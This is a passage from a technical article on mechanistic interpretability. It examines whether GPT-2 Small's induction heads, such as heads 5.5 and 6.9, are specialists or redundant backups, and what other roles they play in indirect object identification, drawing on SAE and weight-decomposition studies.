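Head 6.9 differs from 5.5 in at least one other way. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested a variant of the IOI sentences that repeats both names. In the full model, 5.5 responded about equally to the two repeated names, while 6.9 strongly favoured the one the model should not predict. Prefix length probably doesn't explain this difference. Head 6.9 is one layer later, so it can use information that 5.5 can't, including the output of the layer 5 heads.

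Induction heads in other models also vary in ways that have little to do with match length. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times in a row and examined heads in layer 15. Head 15.1 attended mainly to the latest repetition and 15.6 to the first, while 15.4 spread its attention over all of them. Head 15.7 also attended to tokens around the expected one. When the researchers scrambled the word order of the third repetition, 15.4 and 15.7 nearly stopped attending to it. Matching more than one token would be enough to explain this, since scrambling keeps the same words but changes their neighbours.

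Saanum and Schulz then mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, each occurring three times. Head 15.7 at first attended to all earlier versions alike, and later mainly to earlier copies of the current one. They took this as a sign of learning within the text, but the evidence isn't clear-cut, because early in the sequence there are few or no earlier copies of the current version for the head to attend to.

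*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) found that even the two induction heads in a two-layer model specialised in different kinds of text. A measure of head complexity on computer code also rose several thousand training steps later in one head than in the other.

### Spare heads

The rival explanation is that some of these heads largely duplicate others. Training can produce a second induction head even if it lowers the loss only a little more.

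Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, give the clearest example. They trained two-layer models without MLPs on a simple labeling task. The model sees two images, each followed by a label, then sees one of the images again and has to repeat its label. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. The model was 98% accurate with only the strongest head switched on, and about as accurate with only that head switched off. The match in this task is always a single item, so the heads can't have been specializing in different prefix lengths.

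Singh and colleagues also trained the model with just one second-layer head available. Each head learned the task almost perfectly on its own, but more slowly than the full set. Extra induction heads may therefore exist because they speed up learning, even if the finished model could do without most of them. The redundancy appeared without dropout, so dropout isn't needed to explain it, although it may still contribute in GPT-2. The previous-token heads were also partly interchangeable, since each of the three could support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

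*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces induction heads back to the training texts that produce them and reports a similar result in the language model Pythia-160M. In its experiments, some heads' induction scores fell while others rose, as if the total amount of induction mattered more than which heads performed it. In the much smaller Pythia-14M, most heads' scores moved in the same direction.

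Within the GPT-2 family, surplus grows with size. Wang removed the five heads with the highest induction scores from three of the models:

| Model | Attention heads | Induction gain destroyed | Loss on the copy, before and after (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 60.8% | 0.21, 7.65 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 4.7% | 0.20, 0.62 |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 3.6% | 0.24, 0.59 |

GPT-2 Medium and Large evidently have enough other heads to continue copying, but GPT-2 Small does not. Its top five heads therefore can't all be redundant at once, though any one of them might be.

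These removals used repeated random blocks, where nearly every match is long. On long matches, heads 5.1 and 5.5 attend to the same token and can replace each other. They may not be able to replace each other after "before the end of", or in a name that recurs after a new word. Two heads can be redundant on the standard test and still do different work on prose, so the two explanations are compatible.

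Removing heads 5.1 and 5.5, separately and together, and measuring how much predictions worsen at each prefix length would show how much each explanation accounts for. If the heads are specialists, removing 5.5 should mostly hurt predictions after one-token matches, and removing 5.1 should mostly hurt those after longer matches. If they are backups for each other, removing either one alone should have little effect at any length, but removing both should hurt predictions more. No one seems to have published this experiment on GPT-2 Small.

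## What else these heads do

By definition, an induction head raises the predicted probability of the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. That prediction is useless on IOI sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". At the second "John", Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", which isn't a sensible next word there. Later heads instead use these two heads' output as information about where "John" appeared before.

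### The position signal

Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads send the name movers two signals. The token signal identifies the repeated name, so the name movers attend less to that name wherever it occurs. The position signal, which has the larger effect, identifies where the name first occurred, so they attend less to that position whichever name is there.

To find its source, they replaced the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads with those heads' output on other sentences. When the repeated name had first appeared in a different place in those sentences, the logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. When a different name was repeated in the same place, the drop was less than 8% as large. So these heads mostly supply position information. An induction head still relies on the name to locate the right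 place, but its output depends on what is there.

Wang and colleagues patched both classes of head together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the signal comes from heads 5.5 and 6.9. They also didn't determine how the heads encode the position.

### Before or after "and"

In these sentences "and" joins the first two names, so moving the repeated name to the other place also moves it to the other side of "and". In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane and colleagues found that the side of "and" is what matters. They rewrote layer 5's attention output as SAE features plus a remainder, then set one feature at a time to zero. Hundreds of features were active at the second "John" in at least one sentence, but only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average when removed. All three seemed to respond to repeated tokens that had earlier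 come before or after "and".

They then tested this idea without the SAE. They replaced every name and added filler text at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name, but kept the first occurrence on the same side of "and". Using the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" from these altered sentences preserved 93% of the logit difference, where setting those outputs to zero counts as 0%. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The signal therefore can't be mainly the name's absolute position or the distance between its two occurrences. It also can't be just the order of the names, because "alongside" leaves that unchanged.

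Other replacements for "and" preserved between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus"), so the signal may respond partly to words that work like "and". Some of what survives is probably unrelated to position, since zeroing the attention output of two whole layers removes much more than this signal.

Kissane and colleagues also traced how the signal affects the name mover 9.9 through the S-inhibition head 8.6:

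| Start of the sentence | Token after the first "John" | What the layer 5 features indicate at the second "John" | Effect on attention to the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went | went | this name came after "and" | less attention to "John" |
| When John and Mary went | and | this name came before "and" | more attention to "Mary" |

Eight pairs of SAE features explained 62% of the variation in these attention scores. Even "S-inhibition" is an incomplete label, because in the second row the head promotes the right name instead of inhibiting the wrong one.

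Ordinary induction could produce the signal in the second row. The token after the first "John" is "and", so an induction head at the second "John" would attend to "and" and copy it. A later head could use this as a sign that the name came before "and". In the first row, copying "went" wouldn't show that "and" came before "John". Some earlier head would have to move that information to "went", or the signal could come from a head such as 5.9, which attends to words before the first "John". No one seems to have tested either possibility.

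### A survey of all 144 heads

To look for roles beyond IOI sentences, Kissane and colleagues used their SAEs to inspect every head in the model. They estimated each head's share of each feature from the SAE weights, as they had when comparing Heads 5.1 and 5.5.

For example, one feature in layer 2 responds to tokens that follow "Dave". Head 2.2 has the largest share of it, 0.18, but Heads 2.4 and 2.9 have 0.17 and 0.14. An even split would give every head 0.08. The survey concentrated on features that belong more clearly to one head. For each head, Krzyzanowski judged whether the ten features with the largest share were related:

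| Top ten features | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two distinct groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More varied | 118 | 81.9% |

An estimated 90% or more of heads are polysemantic, meaning they have several unrelated roles. This figure includes all heads outside the first row, eight of which have only one or two stray features. Without those eight, it is 85%.

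The heads involved in copying are unusually consistent. Head 4.11, whose top features all concern the previous token, and the induction heads 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10 are among the 14 candidates for having a single role. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are not among the candidates, although the only role the published summary lists for them is induction, on long matches in the case of 5.1. The 90% figure describes the whole model and is a poor guide to these heads.

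Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that being on the list of candidates is only weak evidence that a head has a single role. Ten features per head covers at most 1,440 of the about 344,000 features across the twelve SAEs. For example, the summary doesn't list head 6.9's role in IOI separately from induction.

The survey can also make a head look more varied than it is. Head 5.10's top ten features all respond to the subject of the text and promote related words. Krzyzanowski classed the head as polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated to each other, but one could equally call it a general context head.

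The researchers checked one case without relying on the SAE. The top features of Head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and completes web addresses. They built a set of texts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks. This is good evidence that one head can do two unrelated things, but they didn't run the same check on any induction head.

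### Names in the attention of Head 4.11

Cao and colleagues found that Head 4.11, a previous-token head, uses information about names as well as position. They decompose the weights so that an attention score is approximately a sum over pairs of active components, one from the query and one from the key.

Cao and colleagues examined the attention from "went" to "John" in a single IOI sentence. The four strongest pairs of query and key components consisted of components active on every token except the first. Other strong pairs matched a query component for tokens that follow a name with a key component for names. When they deleted components of both types from the weights, the head's attention to the previous token weakened at many positions. Deleting the name-related components changed the attention from "went" to "John" the most.

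This helps answer the open question of what Head 4.11 matches. By layer 4, the vector at "went" already seems to indicate that the preceding token is a name, presumably because of earlier heads such as 2.2. Head 4.11 can use this to attend to "John" over other nearby tokens. The components active on nearly every token might supply the positional part of the match, though Cao and colleagues didn't test this.

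Head 4.11 attends to the previous token almost perfectly even on random tokens, so names can't be essential to this behavior. The head may have similar components for many other kinds of word. It still attends one token back, though partly by matching content, so the result doesn't show that it has a second role.

The head's output also describes the previous token at more than one level of detail. One output component at "went" indicates that the token follows a name, and another that it follows a name like "John", "James" or "Joan". The more general component contributes strongly to the values of Head 5.5. In the two-head account, previous-token information enters an induction head through its keys. If it also enters through the values, an induction head could pass on information about the token before the one it attends to, which would be useful in IOI but isn't part of ordinary copying.

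### The case that "induction head" is an incomplete label

For Heads 5.5 and 6.9, the argument has four premises:

1. A label fully describes a head only if it covers every way in which the head makes a substantial difference to the model's output.
2. "Induction head" covers one way: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier match and raises that token's logit.
3. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 also make a substantial difference by providing information about where a name appeared.
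4. Providing that information is different from raising the next token's logit.

If all four are true, the label is incomplete. The second follows from the definition. The third has good support, because the four induction heads in the IOI circuit account for much of the circuit's logit difference, and these two are the clearest of the four. The fourth is more doubtful for sentences that begin "When John and Mary", where copying "and" could itself provide the information.

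Whether to accept the first premise depends on what a label is for. A label need not cover every use of the thing it names, so a researcher who uses "induction head" only to mean a head that passes a test on random tokens can consistently reject the premise. The argument does count against the common habit of finding an induction head in a circuit and assuming that it must be there to predict the next word.

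The survey gives only weak support for extending the argument to other heads. It shows that unrelated roles are common in GPT-2 Small, but it found no clear second role for heads 6.9, 7.2 or 7.10.

### Do the extra roles matter?

A head might have a feature with an unrelated meaning that hardly ever affects a prediction. Calling the head polysemantic would then be technically correct but unimportant. This is a fair objection to the survey, because a head's share of a feature is calculated from the SAE's weights, which don't show how often the feature is active or how much worse the model predicts without it.

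The objection is weaker for IOI, where the researchers measured the effect on the model's answers. But IOI covers only a narrow set of sentences, and no one seems to have measured how much of Head 5.5's effect on ordinary text comes from roles other than copying.

In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues studied a feature that predicts "board" by induction and is produced almost entirely by one induction head. When they removed the feature over 10 million tokens of text, 82% of the resulting increase in loss came from places where "board" was the next token. Repeating this for each of a head's main features in GPT-2 Small would show whether its less typical features matter.

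### Does the count depend on the SAE?

Different SAEs can split the same behaviour into different numbers of features. In the two-layer model, 586 features each had at least 60% of their weight in one induction head. To check whether these were induction features, Kissane and colleagues tested whether each one stayed inactive before the first occurrence of a pair such as "black board" but became active when "black" recurred. Of the 586 features, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 control features. So a head that has one behaviour can have hundreds of features, one for each token it might copy.

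Luger and colleagues make the same criticism of SAEs for attention outputs. Each SAE feature writes in a single direction, but copying needs many directions to distinguish the tokens it might copy, so the SAE has to split copying among many features, even if copying is better understood as one behaviour.

The survey partly avoids this problem by counting groups of related features, so "the next token is 'board' by induction" and "the next token is a hyphen by induction" count as one group. But the grouping requires judgement, as Head 5.10 shows, and depends on the quality of the features. In a random sample of 30 features per layer, 20% in layer 5 and 23% in layer 6 had no clear meaning. A different SAE could therefore change the 90% estimate, but not the results for Head 10.2 or the test with "alongside", which don't depend on an SAE.

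### One mechanism with several uses

The hardest objection to answer is that a head can do the same thing every time while the rest of the model uses its output differently, so the label "induction head" is still right. On random tokens, Head 5.5 finds the token that followed the current token's last occurrence, and the model uses this to predict the next token. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the head does the same search, but later heads use the result to avoid predicting the repeated name.

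Some evidence for this comes from the weights. Cao and colleagues found a component of Head 5.5's output that matters in IOI and is one of the strongest inputs to the S-inhibition head 8.6. The same component is much more active on the second copy of a random sequence than on the first, so Head 5.5 seems to write in the same direction in both situations. But this doesn't prove that the direction represents copying. Every token in the second copy has occurred before, so a component that only marks repeated tokens would show the same difference.

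Luger and colleagues use two heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 to show how to tell whether a head has one mechanism or several. One head attends from the "776" of 1776 to the "1", from the end of a split word to its beginning, and from one line break to an earlier one. Its queries, keys and outputs fall into separate clusters for these three behaviours, so it probably has three roles. The other head helps answer multiple-choice questions, classify sentiment and follow dialogue, but its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud. The features involved in these tasks are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The researchers' best guess is that this head has one general role, which is to find and copy content that the model has already marked as relevant.

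One could do the same for Head 5.5 by collecting its queries, keys and outputs on random repeats, IOI sentences and ordinary web text, then checking whether they form separate clusters. Separate clusters would suggest that the head uses several mechanisms but wouldn't prove it, because the differences between clusters may not affect what the head does. No one seems to have published this kind of analysis for GPT-2 Small's induction heads.

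Even if the objection is right, it justifies the label only as a description of the mechanism. Predicting what happens when Head 5.5 fails still requires knowing about its use in IOI.

A single head can have more than one role because its output has 64 dimensions. It can write a copied token in some directions and unrelated information in others. Luger and colleagues point out that an MLP neuron can't do this because it writes in only one direction. Later components need other neurons' outputs to determine which of a polysemantic neuron's meanings applies, but they may be able to distinguish a head's roles using only that head's output.

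### Three meanings of the label

Much of the disagreement comes from using "induction head" in three different senses:

| Meaning | What would show it | Evidence in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour on random repeats | The head attends to the token that followed last time and raises its logit | Heads 5.5 and 6.9 pass both tests; 5.1, 7.2 and 7.10 have high attention scores |
| A mechanism | The head finds the match in information that a previous-token head wrote | Path patching for 5.5 and 6.9; mainly the weights for 5.1, 7.2 and 7.10 |
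| The head's whole function | Induction accounts for what the head contributes on all kinds of text | Not shown for any head; IOI counts against it for 5.5 and 6.9 |

A head can fit one meaning of "induction head" without fitting the others. A name mover head, for example, may show some of the induction behaviour without using the induction mechanism. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, head 5.5 uses the mechanism for something other than predicting the next word.

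The behavioural meaning also leaves out heads that copy something other than exact tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* tested larger models, including Llama-2-7b, by moving a head's output into a new text. Some heads raised the probability of the next token of a copied word. Others also raised the probability of the token after that, which suggests that they copy the whole word. The paper calls this second group concept induction heads.

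In Llama-2-7b, removing the token-copying heads quickly ruined the copying of nonsense but affected translation less. Removing the concept heads quickly damaged translation and left nonsense copying intact. Removing either set had little effect on copying English words, presumably because either kind is enough. A test on random tokens would favour the token-copying heads, since such a string has no meaning to copy. No one seems to have run the equivalent removal experiment on GPT-2 Small.

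### Naming features instead of heads

If heads have several roles, it might be better to name the roles instead of the heads. Luger and colleagues propose looking for "attentional features", units like attention heads but with one role each. A head with three roles would contribute to three features, and one feature could spread across several heads. The "Dave" feature in GPT-2 Small is consistent with this because it divides its weight among at least three heads, although an SAE feature describes only what the heads write.

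In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary results from training networks to imitate one attention layer of an 18-layer model. The networks used 100,000 features, each of which could combine the attention patterns of several heads. When every feature was restricted to a single head, the networks usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The restricted features were also harder to interpret and more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens.

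Induction matches a named set of heads more closely than most behaviours do. Jermyn and colleagues found that induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, often in nearly identical proportions. But the groups of features that shared an attention pattern varied smoothly in size, with no natural break between narrow and broad behaviours, so we couldn't determine how many roles a head has by naming features.

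SAE features of attention outputs are also less practical here because they describe only what a head writes, while the two-head account is mainly about where a head attends. Replacing the name "induction head" with 450 features such as "'board' is next by induction" would hide what those features have in common.

Whether to name a head or specific features depends on the claim. A study of how well the model copies random tokens without Head 5.5 can name the head. An explanation of how the model avoids repeating "John" is more precise if it names the features for repeated tokens that came before or after "and", because removing most of the layer's other features hardly affects the answer.
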